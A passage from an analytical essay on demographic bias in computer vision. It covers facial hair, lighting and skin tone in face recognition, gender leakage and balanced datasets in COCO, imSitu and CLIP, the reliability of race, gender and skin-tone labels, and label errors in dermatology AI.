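The result also does not fully hold for pictures from the web. When Wu and Bowyer matched photographs in BA-test by the visible area of the face, the gender gap in same-person scores fell by 24% on average, but the gap for different-person pairs grew among Indian and white people. When they also removed men with facial hair, the same-person gap for Black people grew to more than twice its original size. Hair may account for a larger share of the remaining differences in mugshots and the indoor portraits from Notre Dame, because those photographs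 have steady lighting and frontal poses.

### Beards in the training set

If facial hair affects accuracy, a developer might try to balance it in training. Ozturk, Wu and Bowyer (2024), in *Can the accuracy bias by facial hairstyle be reduced through balancing the training data?*, selected 5,000 men who each had at least 12 clean-shaven photographs and at least 12 with facial hair. They trained networks on 12 photographs of each man and varied how many showed facial hair. They kept the men, the number of images and 60,000 photographs of women the same, which makes the experiment better controlled than most tests of racial or gender balance.

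The table shows some results on MORPH. A higher d′ means that a network is better at separating same-person pairs from different-person pairs.

| Men's training photographs | African American: both shaven | One with facial hair | Both with facial hair | White: both shaven | One with facial hair | Both with facial hair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clean-shaven | 5.17 | 5.29 | 5.75 | 5.35 | 4.76 | 5.36 |
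| Half and half | 5.18 | 5.36 | 6.00 | 5.34 | 5.00 | 5.65 |
| All with facial hair | 5.12 | 5.19 | 5.91 | 5.16 | 4.52 | 5.50 |

Training on an even mix of photographs with and without facial hair helped most with the hardest case, pairs of photographs of white men in which only one shows facial hair. But the gap between the best and worst results in the row was 1.00, almost the same as with training on clean-shaven photographs alone. Painting beards or random pixels onto clean-shaven faces during training did not close the gap either.

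Larger training sets raised every score and widened the differences. With 12 million training images, d′ ranged from 7.95 for white men bearded in one photograph to 11.01 for African American men bearded in two. But errors are rare at such high values, so a wider gap in d′ does not necessarily mean a wider gap in error rates.

The networks did better on white men if the men in both photographs were clean-shaven and better on African American men otherwise. An auditor could therefore reach opposite conclusions about racial bias from two test sets with equal numbers of each group, depending on how many of the men had shaved. Real collections do differ in facial hair. *Logical Consistency and Greater Descriptive Power for Facial Hair Attribute Learning* (2023) reports that over 75% of Asian men's images were clean-shaven and under 6% showed a beard from one side of the face to the other.

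Scarcity in training data may still matter for some combinations of demographic group and appearance. *CounterFace* (2024), which adds features to synthetic faces, found that a thick beard affected results for East Asian men differently from other men's, and suggests that training datasets contain few East Asian men with beards. *Beard Segmentation and Recognition Bias* (2023) reports that another remedy, adjusting the match threshold to the facial hair in each pair of images, greatly reduces the variation in false match rates without changing the training. Unlike a threshold for each race, this doesn't require a record of the person's race, because the beard is visible in the image.

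### What the camera fails to record

A camera can capture only a limited range of brightness. If dark skin gets too little light, or very light skin too much, neighbouring parts of a face get almost the same pixel value. The shading that shows the shape of a cheek then disappears, and processing cannot fully restore it.

*Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (Wu, Albiero and colleagues, 2022) reports that the average brightness of facial skin in MORPH was 139 for African American men, 144 for African American women, 188 for white men and 191 for white women. With ArcFace set to a threshold that gave white men a false match rate (FMR) of 0.01%, white men's FMR rose from 0.0096% for moderately bright pairs to 0.0255% when both photographs were among the brightest 5%. African American women's rose from 0.33% to 0.49% when both photographs were under-exposed. Badly exposed photographs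 of two strangers look more alike because the details that would distinguish the faces are missing. When one photograph is dark and the other bright, the system makes fewer false matches but more often fails to match two photographs of the same person.

But exposure explains little of the gap in false matches. Even among moderately bright pairs, African American women's FMR was 34 times that of white men with ArcFace. With a commercial system, it was less than three times as high on the same photographs, and African American men's FMR was about a third of white men's. The choice of algorithm evidently mattered far more than the light. This fits NIST's view that poor photography raises false negatives, while false positives come mainly from similar facial anatomy, although bad exposure also raised false matches in Wu and colleagues' data.

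Over-exposure can put light-skinned people at a disadvantage. White women in MORPH have lower same-person scores than African American women. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues, 2025) selected pairs from both groups with the same difference in brightness between the two photographs. This reduced the gap in scores, measured by d′, by 24% for the 10,000 pairs with the smallest differences and by 47% for the 1,000 with the smallest. Selecting pairs by the pattern of light and dark across the face reduced it by 58%, but this figure is probably too optimistic because the researchers chose that selection after seeing which patterns had small gaps.

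*Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition* (Cook, Howard and colleagues, 2019) provides better evidence about cameras because it varied them. In the experiment, 363 volunteers used 11 commercial systems for taking face photographs, and a single algorithm compared the photographs. People with darker skin had slower transactions and lower same-person scores. Measured skin reflectance predicted these differences better than self-reported race. The effect of reflectance on the scores varied between systems and was almost negligible for the most accurate one. The people and the algorithm were the same, so this variation must come from how the systems took the pictures. Lower scores do not always lead to errors, because they can still be above the threshold.

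A larger analysis by the same group supports the same conclusion. Sirotin and Vemury (2021) fitted statistical models to the same-person scores of 148 combinations of camera and algorithm. Including skin lightness improved the fit for 61% of the combinations, while including race improved it for only 6%.

Some systems fail before they compare any faces. In *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*, Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025) had 624 volunteers use two kiosks designed for travellers. One kiosk failed to get a usable picture of 2 people, and the other failed for 44. To find out why, the researchers ran three free face detectors on the better kiosk's pictures. An older detector missed 8.4% of the faces. After allowing for other factors, they estimated its failure rate at 0.28% for the lightest skin in the sample and 24.34% for the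 darkest. A newer detector, based on a neural network, found every face in the same pictures, so the faces the older one missed were detectable. On carefully posed photographs of the same volunteers, the older detector missed only 0.32%, so a developer who tested it only on portraits would not have noticed the problem.

### Whether to match at all

Matching test images for hair, makeup or lighting can make a system look fair to people it fails more often in practice. A woman whose hair hides part of her face at a passport gate is not helped if the system would do as badly with a man who had the same hair. Bhatta and colleagues' matched sets kept only 6% to 9% of the women's photographs, so their results describe a small and unusual selection of women.

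The age of the reference photograph raises the same problem. Sirotin and Vemury found that gender affected same-person scores in 46% of their models, generally in men's favour, when the reference photographs were taken on earlier days. The effect was less than half as common with same-day photographs, perhaps because women's appearance changes more from day to day. A test with same-day photographs would hide much of women's disadvantage, but a passport photograph can be years old.

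The objection is right about what users experience, and an auditor who wants to measure that should report the unmatched gap. But a developer can't tell from that gap what to fix. In the invented example at the start of this section, buying a lamp would help more than collecting more faces. Matching for beards also removes an advantage that men have in false matches, so it doesn't only hide a disadvantage for women. An audit can report both the matched and unmatched gaps if its test set records the relevant features, as Sony AI's FHIBE does for hair and lighting.

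How much weight a matched result deserves also depends on whether people can change the feature. A traveller can take off a hat, and Bhatta and colleagues suggest asking people to pull their hair back for controlled photographs. But this doesn't help with a still from a shop camera, and some people cover their heads for religious reasons, so the software has to handle the difference in these cases. *Goldilocks Test Sets for Face Verification* (2024) tests this by making facial hair misleading. Its same-person pairs show a man with and without a full beard, and its different-person pairs show two men with full beards.

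### Gender leakage in everyday scenes

In pictures of everyday scenes, the setting can indicate a person's gender even when the model's task doesn't involve gender. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, studied this with COCO, whose target labels are objects, and imSitu, whose target labels are activities such as cooking. They trained a small network to predict a person's gender from the target labels alone. Its accuracy, which they called leakage, was 67.7% on COCO and 68.3% on imSitu. Chance would give 50%, because they tested it on equal numbers of men and women.

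Wang and colleagues then trained image models to recognise the objects and activities, and used another network to predict gender from the models' outputs. A model's errors usually hide some of the information in the labels, so for a fair comparison the researchers changed target labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the model. If gender could be predicted more accurately from the outputs than from these altered labels, the model had amplified the association.

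To balance the data, they removed images until each object or activity appeared about equally often with men and women.

| Training set | Men | Women | Leakage from altered labels | Leakage from model | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 16,225 | 6,601 | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 points |
| COCO, balanced | 3,078 | 3,078 | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 points |
| imSitu, original | 14,199 | 10,102 | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 points |
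| imSitu, balanced | 7,342 | 7,342 | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 points |

Balancing brought leakage from the labels close to chance. It lowered leakage from the models by about seven points on COCO and two on imSitu, but slightly increased amplification. The models also became less accurate, because the balanced sets were much smaller.

Wang and colleagues suspect that models use unlabelled parts of an image as shortcuts. For example, the training images may show equal numbers of men and women cooking, but children may often appear in those scenes. The model may learn to treat children as a sign of cooking. If children appear with women more often than with men across the whole dataset, the model will wrongly predict cooking for more women than men. To prevent this, a developer would have to balance the dataset for children and every other object that could serve as a clue.

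The size of the amplification is less certain than it appears in the table. The second guessing network received the model's graded scores, while the first received only yes-or-no labels, which carry less information. Some of the difference may come from this. Leakage also differs from an error rate, since a model could reveal gender through its outputs while being equally accurate for men and women. Wang and colleagues had more success when they removed signs of gender with a method similar to DANN. This method reduced amplification by 53% to 67% and lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 points.

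### Models trained on images and captions

There are even more possible clues for a model like CLIP, which learns from web images and their captions. It has one network for images and one for text, trained together so that an image's embedding is similar to that of its own caption and dissimilar to those of other captions. Users can then classify a picture by comparing it with any words they choose, such as "pilot" or "nurse". The captions act as target labels, so the model also learns the prejudice in them. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) gives the example of derogatory captions on many pictures of women, which would teach the model to associate women with negative sentiment.

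Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, distinguish two kinds of imbalance in a dataset. Representation bias means that a group's share of the images differs from a chosen target, for instance if 80% show men and the target is 50%. Equal counts of men and women would remove this bias but not association bias, which means that a label is more common with one group than another. If 3% of men's pictures and 1% of women's involved the word "pilot" (invented figures), the association bias for that label would be two percentage points.

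The researchers trained more than 150 models, each on a billion image-caption pairs. They used the original data, data balanced for gender and occupation, or data also balanced for proxies such as "computer" and "briefcase". These proxies play the same role as the children in the cooking example. Even after balancing, a model might associate pilots with men because cockpits look like machines, which appear with men elsewhere in the data.

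Balancing reduced both kinds of bias in the models. The test for representation bias measured whether a model favoured "man" or "woman" across 8,000 varied images, where on average it should favour neither. Balancing proxies as well improved results on this test but worsened the associations between gender and occupation, probably because the data could not satisfy so many constraints at once. Using balanced data in the last 10% of training was enough to correct most of the general preference for "man" or "woman", but associations with occupations weakened only gradually, in line with the total time spent on balanced data. Briefly fine-tuning a finished model on balanced images may therefore correct the general preference but leave much of the occupational bias.

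This is a better result for balancing than Wang and colleagues', probably because the tests differ. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues measured associations with the occupations they had balanced, whereas Wang and colleagues' guessing network could use any trace of gender in the outputs. Balancing also improved image classification but made the matching of images to captions worse. Cleaner data and a newer training method seemed to offset that loss. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues still conclude that balancing is not enough to make models behave fairly in use.

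Better models alone may not solve the problem. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) found that training data predicts the associations in models of this type. In its gender tests, models that performed better on ordinary tasks tended to associate men more strongly with positive words.

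## What labels of age, gender and skin tone measure

Every count of a group relies on group labels, and premise 4 of the argument for wider collection assumes that these labels are right. Wrong labels can make a dataset seem to cover a group when it doesn't, and they usually make the gap between two groups look smaller than it is.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a system makes errors on 2% of group A and 10% of group B. The groups are equal in size, and 20% of the people in each carry the other group's label. An auditor who sorts the results by label will measure

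labelled A: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%

labelled B: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%

The true gap is 8 points, but it looks like 4.8. More generally, if a share a of the people labelled A belong to B, and a share b of those labelled B belong to A, then

measured gap = (1 − a − b) × true gap

Wrong labels distort the measured gap more when one group is small. Suppose A has 900 members, B has 100, and the same 20% of labels are wrong in each group. Then 80 members of B and 180 members of A are labeled B, so the dataset appears to contain 260 members of B instead of 100, and the measured gap falls to about 2.2 points.

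This arithmetic assumes that the wrong labels are unrelated to the system's errors. If under-exposed photographs make light-skinned people look dark and also make the system fail, the wrong labels could widen a measured gap in error rates between skin-tone groups or create one.

### Attributes that are easy to confuse

Skin tone is how light or dark a person's skin is. Race is a social category whose boundaries vary between societies. Ethnicity refers to shared ancestry, language or culture, and country of birth is a fact from an official record. These attributes are often correlated, so researchers may be tempted to substitute one for another.

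Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, give the example of people from Northeast India, who belong in a "South Asian" category by geography. Some have features more common in East Asia, so an annotator with only a photograph may label them East Asian. A person whose parents are of different races doesn't fit any single category. Where NIST had no record of race, it used country of birth, which would classify a woman born in Kenya to Indian parents as East African. Skin tone doesn't settle such cases either, because it can vary widely within one race and be the same across different races.

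A gender label may record how a person identifies or how they look to others. If annotators and a gender classifier both label a transgender woman male, an audit based on the annotators' labels counts the classifier's answer as correct, while one based on her own description counts it as an error. A dataset with only two gender categories has no correct label for a non-binary person. *AI-Face* (2024), which presents a dataset of AI-generated faces, justifies its two categories by noting that many governments record gender as sex at birth. A generated face has neither a sex at birth nor a gender identity, and *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) points out that labels for such faces can only approximate how viewers perceive them.

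People can look much older or younger than their true age. *AI-Face* sorts faces into five bands of perceived age, with "child" ending at 14, so a girl of 17 who looks 13 would count as a child. Perceived age may be the more useful label for studying how a network responds to childlike faces, but the wrong one for checking whether a product protects minors. Even with a date of birth, working out someone's age in a photograph requires knowing when it was taken.

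### Scales for skin colour

The Fitzpatrick scale, which Buolamwini and Gebru used in their audit, was made in 1975 to help doctors choose doses of ultraviolet light for treating skin disorders in white patients, not to describe colour. It had four types, starting with Type I, which "always burns and never tans". Types V and VI, for brown and dark skin, were added later, so half of the scale still describes people who burn fairly easily. Doctors are supposed to find a patient's type by asking about sunburn and tanning. An annotator with only a photograph can't ask, and Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* that ratings made from photographs are not Fitzpatrick types.

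The Monk scale, which Google released in 2022, describes skin colour directly. The sociologist Ellis Monk designed its ten tones to represent a broader range of people, and annotators choose the one closest to the person's skin. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites evidence that people, especially those with darker skin, find the Fitzpatrick scale less inclusive than alternatives. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) reports that critics of the Monk scale object to its limited range of tones and to inconsistent colours, especially in printed versions.

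A program can also compute skin colour from pixels. It first converts them to a colour system called CIELAB, in which L* runs from 0 for black to 100 for white, a* from green to red, and b* from blue to yellow. The most common measure is the individual typology angle (ITA), in degrees:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

A face counts as light-skinned if its individual typology angle (ITA) is above 28°, and as dark-skinned if it is lower. For example, a face with a lightness (L*) of 65 and a yellowness (b*) of 18 has an ITA of about 40° and counts as light. *Beyond Skin Tone* (Thong, Joniak and Xiang, 2023) found that changing the direction and strength of simulated light on a face could move L* by up to six points. If L* drops to 59 and b* stays the same, the ITA falls to about 27°, and the same person counts as dark-skinned.

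### Why light to dark is not enough

ITA leaves out a*, the red component, and the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales both run from light to dark. Thong and colleagues therefore propose a second measurement, the hue angle:

h* = arctan(b* / a*)

The hue angle of skin, h*, normally lies between 0° (red) and 90° (yellow). One study sorted the faces in two widely used collections, classing skin as light if its lightness, L*, was above 60 and as yellow if h* was above 55°.

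| Skin colour | CelebAMask-HQ (30,000 images) | FFHQ (70,000 images) |
|---|---|---|
| Light, red | 47.0% | 52.8% |
| Light, yellow | 27.5% | 13.4% |
| Dark, red | 19.3% | 29.1% |
| Dark, yellow | 6.3% | 4.7% |

Dark skin makes up a quarter to a third of each collection, but dark, yellowish skin is rare, which a check of lightness alone would miss. Thong and colleagues also examined studio photographs of people who had reported their own ethnicity. Lightness separated the Black people from the white people, but it was not enough to separate other groups. Most of the Asian people had yellower skin, and the Indian people had darker skin than most groups but a redder hue than the Black people. Someone collecting images who tracked only lightness could therefore cover the whole range with Black and white people and leave out everyone else. This seems to me the best argument for measuring hue,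 and it holds whether or not models are sensitive to hue.

The evidence that face recognition systems are sensitive to skin hue is mixed. On 1,000 pairs of faces, an ArcFace system verified people with red and yellow skin about equally well (95.4% and 95.1%). It did better on dark, yellow skin (96.8%) than on dark, red skin (92.5%), but these percentages are consistent with 4 errors in 124 pairs and 12 in 161, which are too few errors to establish a reliable difference.

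The effect was larger for smile detection. Thong and colleagues used an image generator to make the skin redder in 30,000 pictures, then tested Microsoft's commercial software on them. The share of non-smiling people it classified correctly fell from 80.8% to 69.8%. Differences between people can't explain the drop, because the same faces were compared before and after editing. But the editing sometimes changed other details, such as the direction of a person's gaze, and those changes might explain it.

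Hue also depends on the photograph. It stayed stable when Thong and colleagues changed the direction and strength of the light, but a colour cast from a lamp or camera can make a face look redder or yellower. They accept this because they want to measure apparent colour, which is what a model receives, rather than the person's true skin colour. An auditor's "yellow" group may therefore include people photographed under yellow lamps.

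### How far annotators agree

Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues tested the Monk scale on 1,515 photographs of 19 people in varied poses and lighting (*Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, 2023). Each photograph received ratings from five trained annotators in each of five countries (India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana). Agreement within each country, measured by the intraclass correlation, was between 0.86 and 0.94. This measure is 1 if annotators always give a person the same rating, and close to 0 if their ratings of one person differ as much as ratings of different people. For 18 of the 19 people, the median rating was within one tone of Monk's own choice.

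Ratings did differ between countries, though. In a smaller test, professional photographers in India mostly gave one person a tone between 3 and 5, while those in the United States chose between 5 and 7. Only three of about 36 images showed a significant difference, close to what chance would produce, but the larger study confirmed that ratings varied by region. The variation was probably small, since each country's median was on average less than one tone from Monk's. When the lighting is poor or unknown, Schumann and colleagues recommend at least ten ratings per image, two from each of five regions, instead of the usual three in total.

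Annotators' skin tone ratings can correlate highly even when they often choose different tones. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) reports an intraclass correlation of 0.94 for Monk ratings of everyday photographs, but annotators chose exactly the same tone only 38.8% of the time and a tone within one step 88% of the time. This agreement is good enough for describing a dataset's overall range. But if an auditor calls tones 1 to 5 "light" and 6 to 10 "dark", a one-step difference can move a person rated 5 or 6 into the other group.

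Ratings may also be wrong in a consistent direction. In *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales*, three annotators rated 810 facial images of 90 patients at a San Francisco hospital on both the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales. Each annotator was consistent, but agreement between annotators was moderate to low. They often gave darker ratings to patients who described themselves as light, and lighter ratings to patients who described themselves as dark. This shifts ratings towards the middle of the scale, so a count based on such labels could understate how many very dark-skinned people took part. The patients may also have misjudged their own skin.

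Details of the annotation task also affect skin tone labels. In *Skin Deep*, Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023) asked 165 people in the United States to mark the lightest and darkest tone that each person in a picture might have. The annotators agreed more about portraits than about close-ups of skin conditions. The portrait ratings may not have been more accurate, because a face also gives clues about race, and annotators who share assumptions about race will tend to agree. Individual annotators gave narrower ranges when the scale ran from dark to light than from light to dark. Agreement did not differ significantly between the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales or with the annotator's own skin tone, but few of the annotators had dark skin.

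Few datasets include enough information to judge such effects. Barrett and colleagues reviewed 50 computer vision papers from 2017 to 2022 that labelled skin tone. Only nine described their procedure, analysed uncertainty and reported how many people had each tone. Eight didn't name the scale. Four used racial terms such as "Asian-skin" as labels, so they reported results by race, not skin tone.

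### Photographs against an instrument

Howard and colleagues could check labels against a physical measurement. They pressed a colormeter, which lights a small patch of skin and records its colour, against both cheeks of 345 volunteers (181 Black and 164 white). They then computed the lightness of the same people's faces from photographs.

Across photographs from different cameras and days, the lightness of the same person's face varied by an average of 38 or 39 points on the 100-point scale. The average difference between the Black and white volunteers was 13 points. All the photographs were taken at one test site with standard office lighting, so photographs from the web are likely to be at least as unreliable for measuring skin tone.

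| Photographs | Correlation with colormeter |
|---|---|
| Various cameras, various days | 0.45 |
| One day, adjusted for the camera | 0.78 |
| One camera, corrected with a grey background | 0.92 |

A photograph can therefore stand in for the instrument, but only if someone has controlled how it was taken.

The volunteers also reported their Fitzpatrick type by answering a question about sunburn and tanning. Their answers explained 48% of the variation in measured lightness, while their race alone explained 72%. Within each racial group, Fitzpatrick type was only weakly related to lightness. Howard and colleagues conclude that computer vision researchers should not use the scale. Their case against it as a measure of colour is strong, but race predicted lightness so well partly because the sample had only two groups, whose average skin tones are far apart. Race would predict lightness less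 well in a sample that also included South Asian and Latino people.

Noisy labels can also lead an auditor to blame the wrong trait for differences in scores. Howard and colleagues simulated similarity scores that depended on gender, age and the colormeter's lightness reading, but not on race. They then used a standard statistical procedure to select the traits that best explained the scores, and repeated it on 1,000 random resamples of the volunteers. With the colormeter readings, the procedure selected lightness in 97.2% of the runs and race in 16.5%. With lightness from the uncontrolled photographs, it selected lightness in 29.2% and race in 99.6%.

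This happens because race is recorded accurately and correlates with true skin lightness, so it provides information that the noisy measurement lacks. An auditor would conclude that the system had a problem with race and might recruit more Black participants, even though the scores depended only on how much light the skin reflected.

### The same racial names for different people

Khan and Fu examined four face datasets, FairFace, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW, which all sort people into Black, white, East Asian and South Asian, although some use slightly different names. They trained a network on each dataset to predict its racial labels, then tested it on all four. The idea is that a network learns whatever rules its dataset's annotators followed, so if two networks label the same face differently, the annotators' rules differed.

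| Network trained on | Accuracy on the same dataset | Average accuracy on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| BFW | 90.3% | 72.2% |
| FairFace | 85.7% | 81.0% |
| LAOFIW | 80.9% | 76.5% |
| RFW | 93.0% | 80.8% |

The four networks agreed best on people labelled Black and worst on those labelled white. Khan and Fu suspected that the high agreement on Black faces came from a narrow choice of people, so they collected 27 to 49 photographs from each of eight ethnic groups. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if the networks agree no more than by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.96 for Koreans, 0.94 for Icelanders and 0.89 for Gambians, but 0.58 for Ethiopians, 0.49 for Sardinians, 0.47 for Filipinos and 0.35 for the Baloch of western South Asia. The datasets seem to agree on people who fit a stereotype and disagree on many others. Disagreement was also concentrated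 in particular people across many of their photographs, so adding more photographs of them would not average the errors away.

Different annotation rules may not fully explain why networks trained on different datasets disagree, because the datasets also contain different kinds of pictures and BFW has only 800 people. Khan and Fu addressed this by splitting each dataset into three parts and training a network on each. For three of the four datasets, networks trained on parts of the same dataset agreed with one another more than networks trained on different datasets did. Khan and Fu take this as evidence of conflicting rules. But parts of the same dataset also contain the same kind of pictures, which would make their networks agree more even if all annotators followed identical rules.

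A developer who fills a shortage of "South Asian" faces from a second dataset may be adding a different population under the same name. A performance gap that closes on one dataset's South Asian faces may therefore remain on another's.

### Ethnicity as a matter of degree

One response is to replace yes-or-no labels with scores. In *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories*, Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025) started with BUPT-BalancedFace, a training set with equal numbers of people labelled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. They added a final layer with one output per category to an existing face recognition network, and trained only that layer on the dataset's labels. For each photograph, the network outputs four probabilities that add up to 1.

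In the simplest version, a person's score is the average probability, across all their photographs, of the category on their label. A category's score is the average of its members' scores. The procedure finds the category with the lowest score, removes its lowest-scoring person, recalculates, and repeats until the dataset reaches a chosen size. This makes the categories' average scores more even, but the categories may not be equal in size. A second version adds up each person's probabilities instead of averaging them, so it tends to keep people with many photographs.

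Neto and colleagues trained face recognition networks on the reduced datasets. For comparison, they also trained networks on datasets from which they had removed people at random while keeping the categories equal. The table shows accuracy on Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW) and its standard deviation across the four categories.

| People kept | How people were removed | Average accuracy | Standard deviation (points) |
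|---|---|---|---|
| 28,000 | None removed | 94.79% | 1.39 |
| 24,500 | At random | 94.36% | 1.39 |
| 24,500 | By average score | 94.65% | 1.13 |
| 24,500 | By summed score | 94.80% | 0.97 |
| 14,000 | At random | 91.75% | 1.62 |
| 14,000 | By average score | 91.75% | 0.55 |
| 14,000 | By summed score | 92.96% | 1.60 |

The summed score with 24,500 people gives the best result, matching the accuracy of the full dataset with less variation between categories. Accuracy on African faces rose from 93.4% to 94.0%, while accuracy on Caucasian faces fell from 96.7% to 96.2%. With 14,000 people, the average score gives very even results, but mostly because accuracy on Caucasian faces is 1.8 points lower than with random removal.

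In another experiment, the researchers removed half the people labelled African. Accuracy on African faces was 92.8% when they kept the highest-scoring half and 90.0% when they kept the lowest-scoring half. For Asian faces, the choice made no difference. The scores provide some information that equal counts don't provide, but how useful it is depends on the category.

Some of the improvement may come from having more photographs per person. The summed score favours people with many photographs, and Gwilliam and colleagues had found that more photographs per person improve accuracy. Wrong labels can't fully explain the result, because the method also beat random removal in most comparisons after Neto and colleagues corrected the labels to match the scores.

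My main reservation is that, as Neto and colleagues acknowledge, a high score shows only that the network can easily assign a face to a category as the dataset defines it. If that definition is a stereotype, the procedure removes the people who don't fit it, and Khan and Fu's results suggest that Ethiopians and Filipinos could be among them. RFW would not necessarily reveal the harm, because the researchers who created it also created the training set. The method needs a test on people with low scores before a developer uses it to decide whom to leave out.

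### Where a label should come from

Self-report is the best source for gender identity, race and ethnicity, which depend on how people see themselves, and for date of birth, which people know. It is expensive to collect, people can choose only among the options on the form, and some decline to answer. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) argues that missing labels change both the gaps an audit finds and the remedy it selects. Self-report is weaker for skin colour. *Validity of a Self-Assessment Skin Tone Palette Compared to a Colorimeter* cites a Norwegian study in which women rated their own skin twice on a ten-point scale, and the reliability between the two ratings was only 0.59.

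Trained annotators are often the only option for photographs of strangers. They are also the right choice for measuring how a system treats people who look a certain way, regardless of how those people identify. But annotators can't tell from a picture how someone identifies, and a developer has to pay for enough of them, from enough places, to show where they disagree.

Instruments measure actual skin colour more consistently than people do. *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* reports an intraclass correlation of 0.98 for three colorimeter readings of the same site, and an agreement of 0.75, on a different measure, between two raters who used the Monk scale in the clinic. The comparison overstates the instrument's advantage, because repeated readings from one device can all be wrong in the same way. A colorimeter also requires the person to be present, and its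 reading includes any tan or makeup they have that day. A clinic reading doesn't show how the same person looked in a badly lit photograph last year, so an audit of image quality also needs the skin's apparent colour in the image.

Software is the cheapest source of labels but can introduce the errors an audit is meant to find. A gender classifier that often mistakes dark-skinned women for men will also put many of them in the wrong group. Schumann and colleagues add that if the software fails to detect a face, the person gets no label and drops out of the audit. *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures* (2025) used a classifier to fill in missing labels for age, gender and race, but the researchers labelled the skin tone of 902 people by hand because they knew of no reliable automatic method.

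An auditor who has cheap labels for everyone can ask a random sample of people to describe themselves and use the answers to estimate a and b, the shares of wrong labels. In the example at the start of this section, both are 20%, and dividing the measured gap of 4.8 points by 0.6 recovers the true gap of 8. This works for age or self-identified race if the wrong labels are unrelated to the system's errors. Apparent skin tone has no true answer to check against, so the auditor can only recalculate the gap with different annotators' labels and report how much it changes.

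## Errors in the labels of what the model must recognise

Collecting images of every group does not help much if the target labels are less accurate for one group. Suppose a dataset includes 1,000 lesions on dark skin, 100 of them malignant, and doctors labelled 20 of those 100 benign. A model that reproduces every label misses 20 cancers but scores 100% in a test with the same labels. A model that classifies every lesion correctly scores only 98%, because the test counts 20 of its correct answers as false positives. If the labels for light skin are all correct, the test shows no gap between skin tones for the model that reproduces the labels, although every cancer it misses is on dark skin.

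Premise 5 of the argument for wider collection assumes this problem away, since it takes target labels to be equally accurate for every group.

### Random errors and one-sided errors

Label errors do different kinds of damage depending on whether they lean one way. Take all the lesions with a certain appearance, and let p be the share of them that are really malignant. If annotators make random slips, so that a share e of both malignant and benign lesions get the wrong label, then

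share labelled malignant = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

If lesions of a given kind have a 60% chance of being malignant (p) and 10% of labels are wrong at random (e), 58% of those lesions will be labelled malignant. A model that classifies a lesion as malignant when the chance is above 50% still gives the right answer, although it may need more images to learn it. But the same error rate can cause false alarms at a lower cut-off. With a cut-off of 10%, which might suit a cancer check, a lesion with a 5% chance of being malignant would appear to have a 14% chance and be flagged.

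If annotators instead label a share m of malignant lesions benign and make no errors in the other direction, then

share labelled malignant = p(1 − m)

If 60% of lesions with a given appearance are cancerous and doctors miss 20% of those cancers, only 48% of the lesions are labelled cancerous. That is less than half, so the model classifies them as benign. More images with the same kind of labels would only make the 48% estimate more precise. The effect is worse if the errors cluster. If doctors nearly always miss one type of cancer on dark skin, the model learns to miss it just as often.

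### Biopsies against visual labels

Most image collections have nothing more reliable to check a doctor's label against. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) built one that does, Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), described in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*. It has 656 photographs of lesions that doctors at Stanford's clinics biopsied between 2010 and 2020. Two specialists reviewed each lesion's laboratory diagnosis to decide whether it was benign or malignant.

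The researchers tried to match each lesion on dark skin (Fitzpatrick types V and VI) with one on light skin (types I and II) that had the same diagnosis, came from a patient of the same sex and similar age, and was photographed at around the same time. This gave 207 images of dark skin (48 malignant) and 208 of light skin (49 malignant). The other 241 images show types III and IV and have no matches.

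Daneshjou and colleagues tested three existing models, ModelDerm, DeepDerm and HAM 10000. On their original test data, the models had ranked a random malignant lesion above a random benign one 88% to 94% of the time. On DDI, they did so 56% to 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Three dermatologists also judged the DDI photographs without knowing the biopsy results.

| | Ranked correctly, light skin | Ranked correctly, dark skin | Cancers found, light skin | Cancers found, dark skin |
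|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 64% | 55% | 41% | 12% |
| DeepDerm | 61% | 50% | 69% | 23% |
| HAM 10000 | 72% | 57% | 2% | 6% |
| Dermatologists | 75% | 62% | 84% | 40% |

HAM 10000 found almost no cancers because the researchers kept the cut-off from its original test, which made it call nearly everything benign.

By majority vote, the dermatologists identified about 41 of the 49 cancers on light skin but only 19 of the 48 on dark skin. (The paper's text gives 72% and 59%, which match neither its table nor its significance test.) They also called a smaller share of benign lesions malignant on dark skin (21%, compared with 40% on light skin), so their errors there leaned towards "benign" and were not just the result of more guessing.

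Part of this difference comes from the mix of cancers. The matching was imperfect, and 32 of the cancers on dark skin were uncommon types, compared with 7 on light skin. The published percentages imply that the dermatologists found uncommon cancers at similarly low rates, 9 of 32 on dark skin and 2 of 7 on light skin, but found only 10 of 16 common cancers on dark skin, compared with 39 of 42 on light skin. With the same mix of cancers as on light skin, they would have found about 58% on dark skin, still far below the 84% they found on light skin. Sixteen common cancers is a small sample, but in a much larger study, 389 dermatologists and 450 primary care doctors were also less accurate at diagnosing skin diseases from images of dark skin, according to the medical news site MDedge.

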